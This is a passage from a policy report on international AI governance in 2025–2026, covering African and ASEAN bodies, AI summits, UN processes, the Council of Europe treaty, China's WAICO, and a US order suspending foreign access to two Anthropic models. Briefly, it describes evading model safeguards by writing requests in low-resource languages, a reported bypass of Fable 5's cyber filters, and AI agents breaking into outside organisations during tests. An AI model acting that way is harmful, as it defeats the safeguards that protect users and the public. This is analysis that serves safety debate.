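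Of these, the council has advanced furthest. Smart Africa's board appointed its fifteen members in November 2025, after more than 400 people applied, according to allAfrica's *The Smart Africa's Board Unveils the inaugural Africa AI Council* (2025). Seven are ministers, from Algeria, Chad, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Togo and Zimbabwe. The eight "independent" members include the Gates Foundation's director for Africa and executives of Google, Microsoft and Orange. These organisations have money and engineers that African governments lack. But Google and Microsoft also sell AI, and the council advises governments on markets, investment and governance, so a recommendation for strict testing before purchase would affect two members' employers.

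The Africa AI Council gives advice but cannot bind governments. It held its first in-person meeting in March 2026, alongside a mobile-phone trade fair in Barcelona. In its strategy, the African Union had complained that most AI meetings take place in rich countries where travel is expensive for Africans. Wolfenden (2026), in *Smart Africa Highlights Key Outcomes from Africa AI Council's First In-Person Meeting*, reports progress on policy coordination, training and partnerships but gives no specific results.

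By December the council had six working groups, on infrastructure, data, talent, markets, investment and governance. On 1 December 2026, Smart Africa and the Digital Impact Alliance launched an "AI Leaders Collective" to help them, according to Africapreneurs' *Smart Africa and DIAL Launch the AI Leaders Collective* (2026). The collective will bring officials and outside experts together for short sessions, each on a single question from one of the groups. The announcement gave no dates for the first sessions and no details of how the organisers would choose participants.

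### Pledges, commitments and spending

Announcements about funding for AI in Africa tend not to distinguish between targets, pledges, commitments and spending. A target is a sum that somebody hopes to raise. A pledge is a promise by a named party to provide a certain amount. The money is committed when that party signs a contract or puts the amount in a budget, and it is spent after that.

By this standard the $60 billion is a target, since no government, company or foundation has publicly promised a share of it. Some press coverage has made it sound firmer. allAfrica called the decision a "landmark resolution" that would lift 11 million people out of poverty and create 500,000 jobs a year by 2030. The New Times' *What the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence means* used the more careful phrase "ambitions to raise" the money.

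Two more proposals followed in 2026. In February, the African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme launched the AI 10 Billion Initiative at a forum in Nairobi (eTrade for all, *African Development Bank, UNDP and partners launch the AI 10 Billion Initiative*, 2026). In November, the bank's former president, Akinwumi Adesina, proposed a $10 billion fund (Whitehead, *Adesina Proposes $10bn Fund to Put Africa at the Front*, 2026).

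| Proposal | Announced | Sum | What it amounts to | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa AI Fund | April 2025 | $60bn | Target; no named contributors | AI Expo Africa |
| AI 10 Billion Initiative | February 2026 | Up to $10bn by 2035 | Target for money to be raised | eTrade for all |
| Africa AI Frontier Technology Fund | November 2026 | $10bn, to anchor a wider $50bn | Suggestion by a former official | Whitehead |

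Adding the three figures together could overstate the total, because the same donors might pay into more than one fund or count the same project twice. The amount committed to each fund is unknown and may be zero. African governments and companies also spend money on AI outside these funds.

The job forecasts also deserve some scepticism. The AI 10 Billion Initiative aims to create 40 million jobs, which comes to $250 a job if it raises the full $10 billion. That could pay for a short course but not for a computer or a workplace, so most of the money needed to create the jobs would have to come from other investors.

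The $60 billion fund could pay for a great deal of testing, training and shared computing, which cost far less than building frontier models. It would not make Africa a rival to the leading developers, since five American technology companies together spend about that much on capital projects every month. The fund comes to about $41 for each of Africa's 1.46 billion people.

### Specialists, computing power and languages

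In April 2025, allAfrica reported that Africans make up 4% of the global AI workforce. They are about 18% of the world's population, according to the African Union, so a person outside Africa is roughly five times as likely to work in AI as a person in Africa. The 4% figure is more than a year old and depends on who counts as an AI worker, but the gap is probably too wide to disappear with better data.

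There is no comparable figure for computing power. Roughly 18% of the world's AI compute is outside the United States and China, and that includes Europe, Japan, India and the Gulf states, so Africa probably has a small fraction of it. Without a count of working processors in African data centres, nobody can check whether the computing promises made in Kigali are being kept.

Africa has more than 2,000 languages, as a speaker noted at *AI Readiness in Africa in a Shifting Geopolitical Landscape*, a 2025 session of the UN-backed Internet Governance Forum. The speaker feared that if outsiders train AI on those languages, the AI will carry the outsiders' cultural biases. The African Union's strategy calls for more investment in software that handles local languages, but it treats this as a matter of inclusion, and its safety chapter doesn't recommend testing whether a model's safeguards work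 in languages such as Hausa or Amharic.

The best-documented safety tests in an African language are the international network's exercises in Kiswahili. Most other widely spoken African languages seem to have no published tests on that scale.

Extending them would take fairly little work. At the scale of the network's language exercise, each language requires translating up to 699 prompts and scoring up to 1,398 answers. If a translator needs five minutes per prompt and two fluent reviewers each need two minutes per answer, one language takes about 150 hours, or nearly four working weeks. Ten languages take about 38 weeks, which is less than a year's work for one person, though in practice at least twenty people would share it. Training the reviewers and settling their disagreements would add to this. Every new model would need fresh scoring, but the translations could be reused.

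The Africa AI Council already has members with AI expertise, including Chenai Chair, who directs the Masakhane African Languages Hub, and Vukosi Marivate, who co-founded Lelapa AI, a company that works on African languages. None of the council's six working groups has safety as its theme, so it is unclear whether the council will ask for safety tests.

### Neighbours or the wider world

Some of the arguments for regional cooperation are strong. The African Union lists barriers that keep Africans out of global AI talks: travel costs, late or missing information about meetings, technical discussions that few officials can follow, and experts leaving for jobs abroad. A regional body can meet closer to home and move at its members' pace. It also includes countries that a smaller group leaves out. The Kigali declaration has 52 African signatories, while Kenya is the only African member of the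 international testing network.

Languages and markets cross borders as well. People speak Hausa in both Nigeria and Niger, and Malay in Malaysia, Singapore and Brunei. If one country tests a model in a shared language, its neighbours can use the results at once. A government in Europe would have little reason to pay for such tests.

The case for regional pooling looks weaker given what the two regions have delivered. ASEAN has published guides and a roadmap and has chosen a city for its secretariat. The African bodies have produced a strategy, a declaration, a council and six working groups. In only two years, the international network has tested models in Kiswahili and Malay, published the results and written a guide for other testers. It has done more for a hospital in Mombasa or Kuala Lumpur than either regional body has. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the international network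 has richer members and started a year before the African council. But the gap in resources is also the main objection to regional pooling among adopting countries, since neighbours tend to lack the same things. If ten governments have no specialist in testing AI agents, forming a network will not give them one.

ASEAN is better placed in this respect because Singapore has such specialists. Africa has skilled researchers too, but global bodies also want them. IDRC, Canada's development research agency, reports that three researchers who lead AI laboratories at African public universities joined the UN's new scientific panel on AI in February 2026. They may bring African evidence to a wider audience, though they will have less time for a continental panel.

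Few of the people involved treat regional and global cooperation as alternatives. Singapore, about to take the ASEAN chair, brought its proposal for common testing standards to the UN, CNA reported. In its *Submission to the UN Call for Written Input*, the Global Center on AI Governance calls for African countries to write rules that suit their own economies, and also for a worldwide convention on AI and human rights and a global fund for computing power in poorer countries. Regional pooling seems to suit adopting countries better for language tests, training and advice on buying AI. A wider body makes more sense for testing whether a model can help build a weapon, because those tests need scarce experts and the developer's cooperation, and the results vary little between countries.

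### Is this AI safety?

A reader worried about catastrophe might object that these bodies are mainly concerned with economic development. Malaysia listed AI Safe among the "Priority Economic Deliverables" of its year as ASEAN chair. Only one of the African council's six themes concerns governance, while the rest concern supply and growth. Officials whose job is to spread AI may also be slow to publicise a danger that would discourage its use.

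A common argument is that reliable local use is itself a safety concern. In November 2026, India and ASEAN promised to use AI responsibly in assessing disaster risks, issuing early warnings and coordinating responses, according to IANS's *India, ASEAN commit to ethical use of AI in disaster management* (2026). A system that mistranslates a flood warning could kill people even if nobody intends harm and the system isn't unusually capable. Kashyap makes a similar point about banks, hospitals and ministries. A regulator needs records from both the supplier, which knows how it tested a model, and the hospital, which alone knows how the model performs on its patients. Someone also has to be responsible when the supplier changes the model or the model fails.

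That reply is convincing for accidents in ordinary use, the harms that most people in adopting countries are likely to encounter first. It is much less convincing for the most serious risks, because a hospital's records will not show whether a model can help design a pathogen, and a regional training course will not stop an AI agent from escaping its developer's control.

Language testing addresses both concerns. Safeguards are usually a little weaker outside English, and anyone with translation software can write a request in the language where a model's safeguards are weakest, then translate the answer back. A weakness in Hausa or Khmer therefore creates a risk everywhere, including for people who speak neither language. So frontier developers and richer governments have a selfish reason to pay for the tests, and African and Southeast Asian reviewers can offer something the developers would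 struggle to produce themselves.

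## AI summits, the United Nations and the Council of Europe treaty

Regional bodies can share translators and training courses, but a government that wants influence over frontier models eventually has to deal with the countries that host the developers. The forums for doing so have grown quickly. The text of the first AI safety summit, in November 2023, had 29 signatories. About ninety governments signed the text of the fourth in February 2026, and 163 countries sent delegations to a United Nations meeting that July. Smaller states have gained influence over what these meetings discuss, but very little over what developers do. The summit texts have also become vaguer about dangerous models as more governments have signed.

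### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

| Summit | Governments that signed | United States and China | Place of safety in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 29, including the EU | Both signed | The main subject |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers' statement) | 28, including the EU | US signed; China attended but did not sign | Shared with innovation and inclusion |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 | China signed; US refused, as did the UK | One theme among many |
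| New Delhi, February 2026 | About 90 | Both signed | Secondary to access and development |

The British government kept the Bletchley Park summit small. The signatories of its declaration warned that general-purpose AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" in areas such as cybersecurity and biotechnology (Natorski, 2025, *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*). Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda were the only African countries to sign.

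The most specific promises of the series, all voluntary, came six months later in Seoul. Ministers agreed to work out the point at which a model's risks would be intolerable without safeguards. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, France's Mistral AI and China's Zhipu, promised to publish thresholds of their own and, in the extreme case, not to develop or release a model whose risks they couldn't keep below them.

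In Paris the French government widened the agenda to jobs, energy use and public-interest AI. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned in his speech against excessive regulation, and the United States did not sign the summit's declaration. Britain also refused to sign, but its stated objections were that the text lacked practical detail on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security.

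India organised the New Delhi summit around people, planet and progress. Research ICT Africa (2026), a South African policy institute, counts 88 signatories, while an article in Tech Policy Press puts the number at more than 90, perhaps because some governments signed late. The institute also describes a shift over the summit series from narrow safety strategies to inclusion, equity and development. Global Partners Digital's *The AI Governance Void* (2026) argues that because the programme covered virtually every AI topic, it was hard to build a broad coalition behind any of them. The group would rather focus on a few achievable goals, such as red lines for certain AI abilities and a standard way of reporting incidents.

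Wider attendance probably helped weaken the safety commitments, since most of the new signatories care more about getting access to AI. But the commitments weakened most between Seoul and Paris, when a new American administration hostile to regulation took office and European governments were competing for AI investment, so a summit with only the original 29 signatories might well have produced a weak text in 2025 too.

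Hosting an AI summit has given countries more influence than attending one. Britain, South Korea, France and India, all non-frontier states, each chose the topics when they hosted, and Switzerland can do the same when it holds the next summit in Geneva in 2027. But hosting is expensive, and a country that only attends gets a few minutes to speak and a text to accept or refuse. Natorski finds that only a few states take part continuously in the most important international work on AI.

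### The UN's Global Dialogue

The UN's main advantage is that almost every country is already a member. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) reports that 118 countries had no part in existing international initiatives on AI governance. In 2024, a UN advisory body proposed a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue. Governments endorsed both that September in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation. The General Assembly created them in August 2025 through resolution 79/325, which it adopted without a vote.

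The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments, companies, scientists and civil-society groups together for two days a year, alongside an existing summit. It has what Camelli and de Mooij call a "non-negotiating format", in which participants exchange experience but do not draft treaties. This makes it easy for reluctant governments to attend, but also lets them leave without promising anything. The Assembly gave the dialogue no new money from the UN's regular budget, so it depends on voluntary contributions and borrowed staff.

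The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance held its first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia as co-chairs. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes all 193 UN members sitting at the same table. However, the two ambassadors' own summary lists delegations from 163 countries, with more than 60 ministers and 3,000 participants, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about adoption and economic growth.

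The organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions before the meeting. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most of the other groups, which included companies and researchers, ranked safety first. A forum where every government has an equal voice will therefore tend to spend its time on skills, computing power and finance. The South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, asked for this focus in its statement to the *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), calling for "financing & measurable progress". An AI-adopting country could reasonably count such an agenda as influence, even if the agenda does little about the gravest risks.

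The meeting was designed not to produce a negotiated agreement, and it did not. Its main institutional idea was a "Dialogue of Dialogues", which would link the many existing efforts on AI governance without creating a world regulator. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) reports a more concrete proposal from Costa Rica for "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027. Governments would agree on terminology, comparable risk categories, compatible incident reports and ways of testing models in several languages. A company could then prepare one set of documents for several regulators, and a regulator in San José would know what "serious" meant in an incident report from Nairobi.

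The dialogue may not last long enough to complete this. The Assembly has authorised only one more session, in New York in May 2027, and António Guterres, its strongest backer, is due to leave office at the end of 2026. Chatham House points out that the next secretary-general can't abolish the dialogue, because the Assembly created it, but could neglect it.

A few smaller states also have access to technology companies through the AI for Good Global Commission, which Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, helped launch in July 2026 under the UN's telecommunications agency. Its roughly 44 members include leaders of countries such as Namibia, Togo and Estonia, as well as executives of Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic. Small countries rarely have such access to the people who decide where chips and data centres go. However, the commission's stated priority is the 2.2 billion people who are still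 offline, and it has no authority over the companies whose executives are members.

### The UN panel and the International AI Safety Report

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The secretary-general ran an open call and proposed a list balanced by region and gender. No more than two members could share a nationality or an employer. Tanner and colleagues report that the candidates came from 140 countries and that those selected represent all five UN regions. The General Assembly appointed the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The United States had let the resolution creating the panel pass six months earlier, but now objected that AI governance was not a matter for the UN.

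The International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the Bletchley Park summit, is meant to inform government policy without recommending any.

| | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Abilities, risks and safeguards of general-purpose AI | AI's effects in seven areas, including the economy, human rights and culture |
| Writers | About 100 experts, with advisers nominated by some 30 governments | 40 members appointed by the General Assembly |
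| Leadership | Yoshua Bengio | Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa |
| Latest edition | February 2026 | Preliminary report, July 2026 |

A government with few experts could use these documents for different purposes. An official deciding whether hospitals may use AI agents needs to know what tests can and can't show, which the Safety Report covers in more depth. Its 2025 edition sorts dangers into malicious use, malfunction and systemic risks, such as the whole banking system depending on a few suppliers. Participants in a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues said that these categories now appear in Chinese AI law. If so, the report has influenced the rules in one of the two countries that matter most, which no summit declaration has clearly done.

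The UN panel's advantage is political, because a minister from Senegal or Peru can cite its work, at home or in a negotiation, as coming from a body their own government helped create. Its members also study questions that many adopting countries ask first, including who gains economically from AI. In the preliminary report, they argued that the divide between countries depends on the capacity to influence AI's development as well as on access to it. They plan shorter papers on the environment, child safety and which kinds of AI rules work. Work on AI rules would help a small ministry most, since it could keep the ministry from copying a law that has failed elsewhere.

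Neither body tests particular products, and an annual report goes out of date quickly. The UN panel estimates that the software tasks AI agents can handle double in size every four to seven months, or grow three to eight times in a year. A ministry relying on last year's report would therefore underestimate the systems on sale. Governments should also be careful about treating agreement between the two reports as independent confirmation, because Bengio leads one and co-chairs the panel behind the other. He was also a lead author of the Singapore Consensus.

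*India AI Impact Summit*, an analysis by the African digital-rights group CIPESA, called the panel's first report a "crucial test" of whether international bodies would reflect African priorities. The attention to development is encouraging. But scientists who serve in a personal capacity can't speak for their governments, and even with a balanced panel, countries still need officials who can question its findings.

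### The Council of Europe convention

The summits and the UN have produced only voluntary texts. The only binding international treaty on AI comes from the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU. Negotiators finished the treaty, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law, in 2024, and it opened for signature that September.

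States that join must make sure that the use of AI by public authorities, or by companies acting for them, respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The convention sets out principles such as transparency, accountability, equality, privacy and reliability. Suppose a welfare ministry uses AI to decide who gets a benefit. The state would have to require:

- an assessment of the risks to people's rights, repeated as the system changes
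- enough documentation for an applicant to challenge the decision
- an effective way to complain to an authority
- notice to people that they are dealing with an AI system, where the context calls for it

States must also consider whether some uses of AI call for a moratorium or a ban.

The convention's duties are much looser for private companies. A state has to address the risks they create, but it can do so either by applying the convention's principles to them directly or by taking "other appropriate measures". States don't have to apply the convention to activities that protect national security, and it doesn't cover national defence. Most research and development also falls outside it until someone tests the system in a way that could affect people's rights. The convention sets no compute threshold and doesn't require anyone to test frontier models for dangerous abilities. Although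 it would help a citizen contest a bad decision, it would do little to stop a laboratory from training a model that could help design a pathogen.

Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, count sixteen signatories to the Council of Europe's AI convention by July 2025, including the EU, the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan. None were from the countries they call the Global Majority. The convention takes effect only after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it, and none had done so by that date. Because signing alone does not make a treaty binding, the American signature means little for developers unless the United States ratifies.

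Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay helped negotiate the Council of Europe convention, but no African state did. Cameroon and Ghana joined the drafting committee as observers in 2025, as Schwab and colleagues note, but the text was already final. They can comment on how the committee interprets the convention and who else joins it, but they can't reopen the choice that leaves private companies so lightly regulated, which matters a great deal to countries that import nearly all their AI.

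African governments could still join the treaty later. Eight non-European countries have joined the Council of Europe's older data-protection convention, including five from Africa (Cabo Verde, Mauritius, Morocco, Senegal and Tunisia). Joining the AI treaty would give citizens protection against their own governments' use of AI, and give those governments a seat at the meetings of member states. But they would be accepting terms that others wrote, a complaint that China has built its own offer around.

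### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. No country publicly joined for a year. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, where the organisation will have its headquarters, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Eight more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed at the end of July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November, 38 countries had signed. China was the first to ratify the agreement, on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). That month, the organisation was still preparing to begin full operations.

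*After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), an analysis by SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, describes how WAICO will work. A council of members will make decisions and a secretariat will carry them out. WAICO has three priorities: training and joint research, matching countries that need AI with suppliers, and supporting the UN's work. The founders promise safe and trustworthy AI, but none of the priorities involves testing frontier models or limiting what developers do.

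Much of the appeal is the practical help that comes with it. At the Shanghai conference, President Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years and offered 30 countries an AI system that warns of dangerous weather. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs also lists planned cooperation centres with ASEAN, the African Union and others. If all 5,000 training places went to the other 37 founding members, each would get only about 27 a year. That is still more than many ministries can arrange themselves, though free Chinese open-weight models probably help them more than any course. Members also keep full control over their own rules, since China presents respect for national sovereignty as a founding principle.

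Ten of WAICO's original 29 signatories were African, as were 13 of the 37 at the end of July, including Kenya, Ethiopia and South Africa. African countries are much better represented there than in the international testing network or in the talks on the European treaty. Participants in the Brookings discussion were therefore wrong to say that WAICO had few African members when they dismissed it as mostly "an optics exercise" with no Western members. Their criticism that it lacked clear commitments was better supported.

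SESEC raises the more serious worry that, because most members have limited technical capacity, the organisation could end up spreading Chinese standards even though it is formally open. If a ministry trains its staff on Chinese tools, buys Chinese systems and adopts the test methods that come with them, changing supplier later becomes expensive. Adopting countries face a similar problem with American technology. A China specialist quoted by Fortune (2026) saw WAICO as Beijing's response to Pax Silica, an American-led group formed to secure supplies of chips and minerals. *Strategic Geopolitical Competition and Africa's AI Future* (Okolo, 2026) describes China and the United States competing for influence over Africa's AI capacity.

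Many governments seem to be avoiding a choice between the United States and China. Kazakhstan joined the US-led Pax Silica in June and signed China's WAICO agreement in July. Georgia has signed both the WAICO agreement and the Council of Europe convention. Seven of ASEAN's eleven members had signed the WAICO agreement by the end of July, including Malaysia but not Singapore. Belonging to several groups is easy while none of them demands much, and it lets a small state use one offer to seek better terms from another. This would become harder if either power asked its partners to use only its own technology.

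### Does a seat bring influence?

Okolo and Raji argue that Western governments and companies dominate AI governance and often push aside the Global Majority's needs. They trace this partly to money and infrastructure. Only 37% of people in Africa were online, against 67% worldwide, and skilled researchers often leave for better-paid jobs abroad. Countries that can't build AI or study it closely have less to contribute when others write the rules. The process makes this worse, because their governments often have only a minor role or are asked to sign a text that others have already drafted. Okolo and Raji want these countries to help start agreements, and see national and regional strategies as a promising way to prepare.

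The record of the Council of Europe convention strongly supports them, as does the summit series up to 2025, which only Britain, South Korea and France had hosted. According to the AI Now Institute, Okolo is also a policy specialist at the UN's digital office, so she has direct experience of the system.

The best reply to Okolo and Raji is that their evidence mostly ends in mid-2025 and much has happened since. India hosted an AI summit. El Salvador's ambassador co-chaired the Geneva dialogue, which several participants in the Brookings discussion saw as the first real chance for governments in the Global South to shape AI governance. The UN panel has members from every region, and Singapore has asked the UN to consider a treaty. These countries are now helping to choose the subjects for discussion, as Okolo and Raji asked.

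Wider participation in the summits addresses the complaint about exclusion better than the one about influence. After New Delhi, Tech Policy Press concluded that inclusion in agendas and declarations had not yet given countries meaningful influence over decisions, and CIPESA called the summit a missed opportunity for Africa. Compute and developers are still in the same two countries. An American company could have ignored the New Delhi declaration even if every African government had helped write it. France and Britain have attended every summit, but they can't order an American laboratory to delay a model either, except where EU law applies.

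More seats would fix only part of the problem. They matter most where a text will later become law or decide who gets money, as with the UN's plans for capacity-building, and least where the signatories lack authority over the companies concerned. Schwab and colleagues suggest that middle powers concentrate on the components any future treaty would need, such as common definitions, incident reports and tests. A country with five AI specialists would gain more from sending one to a technical working group for two years than from sending all five to a two-day summit.

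### Do worldwide rules need a crisis?

In the Chatham House research paper *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) doubt that better summits can produce binding rules. They argue that the United States sees no reason to accept international limits on an industry it can regulate at home, and that China can't accept inspections that would give outsiders access to its models. Middle powers fear losing access to the technology, so they are less willing to accept strict rules. International institutions can't force any of them to act. In their view, rapid progress may become possible only when a disaster makes inaction untenable, because a crisis shortens deadlines and makes vetoes harder to defend.

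They draw on several past crises. The 1986 Chernobyl accident led to international rules on nuclear safety. The financial crisis of 2007–08 led to the Financial Stability Board and stricter capital rules for banks, and the 2017 WannaCry cyberattack led countries to strengthen their cyber authorities. They treat COVID-19 as a warning because governments responded separately to an obvious threat. From these cases, they conclude that crises lead to good rules only when institutions, experts and monitoring already exist. Within five months of Chernobyl, governments agreed on a treaty requiring early notice of nuclear accidents, partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency had already drafted guidelines.

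Governments can sometimes act early. In 1967, before anyone had placed nuclear weapons in orbit, the United States, the Soviet Union and others agreed not to do so. However, both superpowers wanted that treaty, and neither had a large industry that depended on orbiting weapons. The case doesn't suggest that governments will act early on AI, in which American companies invest hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

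Wilkinson and colleagues claim only that a crisis could create an opening for worldwide rules, and they stress that nobody should want a crisis. In the summer of 2026, AI agents broke into outside organisations during tests, and no worldwide rule followed. This doesn't settle whether the theory is right, because the harm may have been too small. But if any incident that fails to produce rules can be called too small, the theory becomes very hard to disprove.

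Chatham House itself gave a more useful reply in its August comment on the Geneva meeting. It argued that countries can agree on terminology, risk categories and incident reports now, because these technical measures don't require the United States and China to trust each other. This is consistent with the crisis argument, since governments would already have these measures in place to use after a disaster. The measures would also be useful if no disaster came.

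The greater danger for smaller states may be exclusion when rules are written in a hurry. The Financial Stability Board's members come from about two dozen countries, and most of the world had no vote on the standards that it and the banking regulators drew up after the 2008 financial crisis. An AI crisis could similarly leave decisions to the United States, China and a few companies. Wilkinson and colleagues advise governments to prepare so that they aren't "locked out". A country with no AI safety institute or developer can't follow some of their advice, such as giving institutes emergency powers and building tools to shut models down. But drafting treaty clauses and agreeing on red lines in advance requires lawyers and diplomats rather than compute, and Costa Rica or Kenya could begin that work before the New York session in May 2027.

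## The 2026 American cut-off of frontier models and the search for a coalition

On 12 June 2026 the US government barred all foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's newest models, and the company shut both down worldwide that evening. The restrictions lasted eighteen days. Britain and Canada had spent the first half of the year calling for middle powers to work together on AI, and the order was a clear example of why. Yet by early December the results were mostly speeches and a British plan for 2027, while many of the likely partners had joined a US-led supply-chain group.

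### Who could use Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in early April. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, and the company considered it too dangerous for public release. Instead, its Project Glasswing programme let selected organisations use the model to repair their own systems before attackers had anything similar. Chatham House counted twelve named partners, mainly American technology companies and banks, and more than forty unnamed ones. American government agencies also had access.

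Other governments wanted access for the same defensive reason, since a flaw in a common operating system exposes a hospital in Manila as much as one in Boston. Britain's AI Security Institute got the model early and published a test of its performance in simulated cyberattacks. In May Anthropic reportedly agreed to brief the Financial Stability Board, and the EU later said the company had offered it access after talks. OpenAI gave the European Commission access to its own hacking model, but most other governments and central banks had access to neither model.

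*How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic extended Mythos access to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries at the start of June. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order under which developers could give federal agencies up to 30 days to test powerful models before wider release. This testing was voluntary, although some press reports called it compulsory.

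### The order of 12 June

A week later Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of Glasswing partners for defensive work. Fable 5, which was open to the public, was the same underlying model with filters to block requests that might help a cyberattack. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, and the US government learned of their report.

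Accounts of what happened next differ. An official quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) said the administration had spent hours on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company received a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down, with no details of the threat. The formal letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). An American official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it (Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

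The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it turned the two models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available. The order named only the two June models, so it is unclear whether foreign partners who already had the April preview also lost access to it.

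Until then, American export controls had mostly covered chips and other hardware (Martin 2026, *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban*). Lawyers at Greenberg Traurig called the order an escalation and told companies to consider whether they needed ways to check the nationality of people who use their AI tools (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*). A bank in Toronto with a hundred Canadian programmers could have complied only by ceasing to use the model.

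### The American case and the objections to it

The administration had a serious reason to act. Anthropic had said that Mythos could find unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and had warned in April that the fallout from such a model "could be severe". Fable 5 offered the public a model of that kind behind a set of filters. If the filters failed badly, anyone with an account would have had abilities that the company had recently thought too dangerous to release, and on 12 June few people could have known how far the bypass reached. Windows Report's *Anthropic's Fable 5 & Mythos AI Banned After Amazon's Warning, Report Claims* reports that officials saw export controls as the fastest way to limit misuse while Anthropic fixed the problem. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that he hoped the company would fix it and that Fable would return to general release.

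Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and exposed only minor, already known flaws. It said that if recalling a widely used product for such a finding became the rule for everyone, it would stop all new releases by frontier developers. The company's later account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), reported that several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could do the same things. If so, keeping foreigners away from Fable 5 did little to keep this particular ability from foreign attackers. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but it also reported that testers at the Commerce Department, which had sent the letter, agreed that its safeguards were extremely strong.

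A ban based on nationality also fits the danger poorly. An American criminal could have used the bypass, while a Canadian hospital trying to repair its network lost the model. The government had no law designed for recalling an unsafe model. It probably used export controls, which restrict transfers to foreigners, because they were available at once. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process with clear rules and technical evidence.

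Some observers instead suspected political retribution against Anthropic. The Pentagon had put the company on a supply-chain blacklist after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* (Albergotti, 2026) left open the possibility of retribution. But the administration also got OpenAI to limit access to its newest model, GPT-5.6, in the same period, so a grudge against Anthropic cannot be the whole explanation.

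### How access returned

On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model and to strengthen American leadership in AI, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. On 30 June, Anthropic was still discussing with the government when its other Glasswing partners, including the foreign ones, could have Mythos 5.

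The company had meanwhile trained a new filter, which blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Users in every country got the new filter. The American government had brought about this worldwide change in under three weeks, without a dedicated law. Supporters of the EU's AI Act hope that European rules will one day change models worldwide in the same way.

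Anthropic also promised to give Washington early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards. It promised to tell officials promptly about serious bypasses, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and help write a voluntary industry standard. Fortune (2026) interprets the early testing as partly a way to avoid more delayed releases. Anthropic said it hoped these arrangements might become a template for global coordination, but they give foreign governments no role. Britain's institute was among the bodies that tested Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its launch, but the order still barred British nationals from using the model.

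### Allied reactions

Leaders of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, met in Évian, France, three days after the order, which had barred the citizens of six of the seven from the models. iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* describes a mild response. The leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give selected countries or companies access to advanced American models, mainly for cyber defence, but did not set one up. Their joint statement asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to study how frontier models could affect financial stability, productivity and jobs.

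Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said it was in both sides' interest for the EU to use the best models. She also praised American efforts to make companies release powerful models responsibly.

At the summit, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led coalition against AI risks. Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, reportedly agreed that the United States could lead it (BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*). This was odd for the politician most closely associated with middle-power independence. But it was practical, because a coalition without the United States could neither restore access to the models nor give orders to American developers.

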